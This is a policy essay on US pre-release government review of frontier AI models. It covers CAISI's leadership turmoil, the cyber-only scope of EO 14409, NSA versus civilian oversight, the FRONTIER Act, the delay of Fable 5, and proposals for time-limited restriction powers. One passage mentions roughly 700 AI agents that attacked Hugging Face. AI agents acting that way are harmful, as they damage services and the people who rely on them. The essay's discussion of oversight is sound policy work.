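CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. People attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In a letter to the Commerce Department dated 13 August, Khanna (2026) asks why officials had also ousted Chris Falls from a leadership post and complains that CAISI had no permanent director.

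The government can answer that it has not lost its ability to test, because the NSA has its own hackers and CAISI is still working. According to Gizmodo, though, some officials think the order gives a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. If so, the government is spreading scarce experts over two teams. To hire more, it would have to bid against companies that can pay far more. Many of the best candidates have also worked for a developer. Strict rules against handling a former employer's models would guard against conflicts of interest and lose less expertise than turning those candidates away.

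EO 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Defenders of the order can argue that a narrow review is more likely to be good, particularly when the NSA leads it and has only a month. CAISI and private testers can cover other dangers. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks and was done before release, when a government cyber review would also take place, so adding biology need not lengthen the wait. It would require paying for biologists and finding an agency other than the NSA to supervise them.

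De Mooy raises the harder problem that officials review one model at a time. Much of the danger may come from systems in which many AI agents share tools, data and permissions, like the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face. Testing such systems costs much more because testers must build a realistic environment, and the developer's customers may later combine the agents in other ways. A sensible start would be to test the agent products the developer itself sells, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

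Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan quotes her. A civilian agency could cover more kinds of danger and would find it easier to publish. It would still need the NSA's help with classified hacking tests, and moving the work would disrupt it for months.

Critics complain that the government has both too little power to stop a release and too much. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory preclearance without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary programme as involuntary licensing in practice, citing what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Both descriptions are fair. Officials have no general power over releases,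 but they kept Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks, and no court had ruled by the time it came back.

De Mooy would limit this discretion with a closed list of outcomes. At the end of a review, officials would have to let the release proceed, attach conditions, limit the deployment, delay it for a set time to get more evidence, or restrict it under a law they name. If they did nothing by the deadline, the developer could go ahead. This default would force officials to decide, but a developer could exploit it by handing over its documents late and letting the time run out. The review period should therefore start only when testers have everything they need.

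None of this helps if a developer refuses to take part and no existing statute applies. The Center for American Progress warns that the present system invites abuse, but accepts that the action against Anthropic's models "may have been legitimate". It thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule him.

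This remedy could do the most harm, because a wrong decision could take a product away from millions of people and a president could use the power against a company he dislikes. Court review reduces that risk only if it is fast, and it was not fast in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A restriction that expired after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it would limit the damage from a mistake and still give officials enough time to check a warning like the one Amazon raised about Fable 5.
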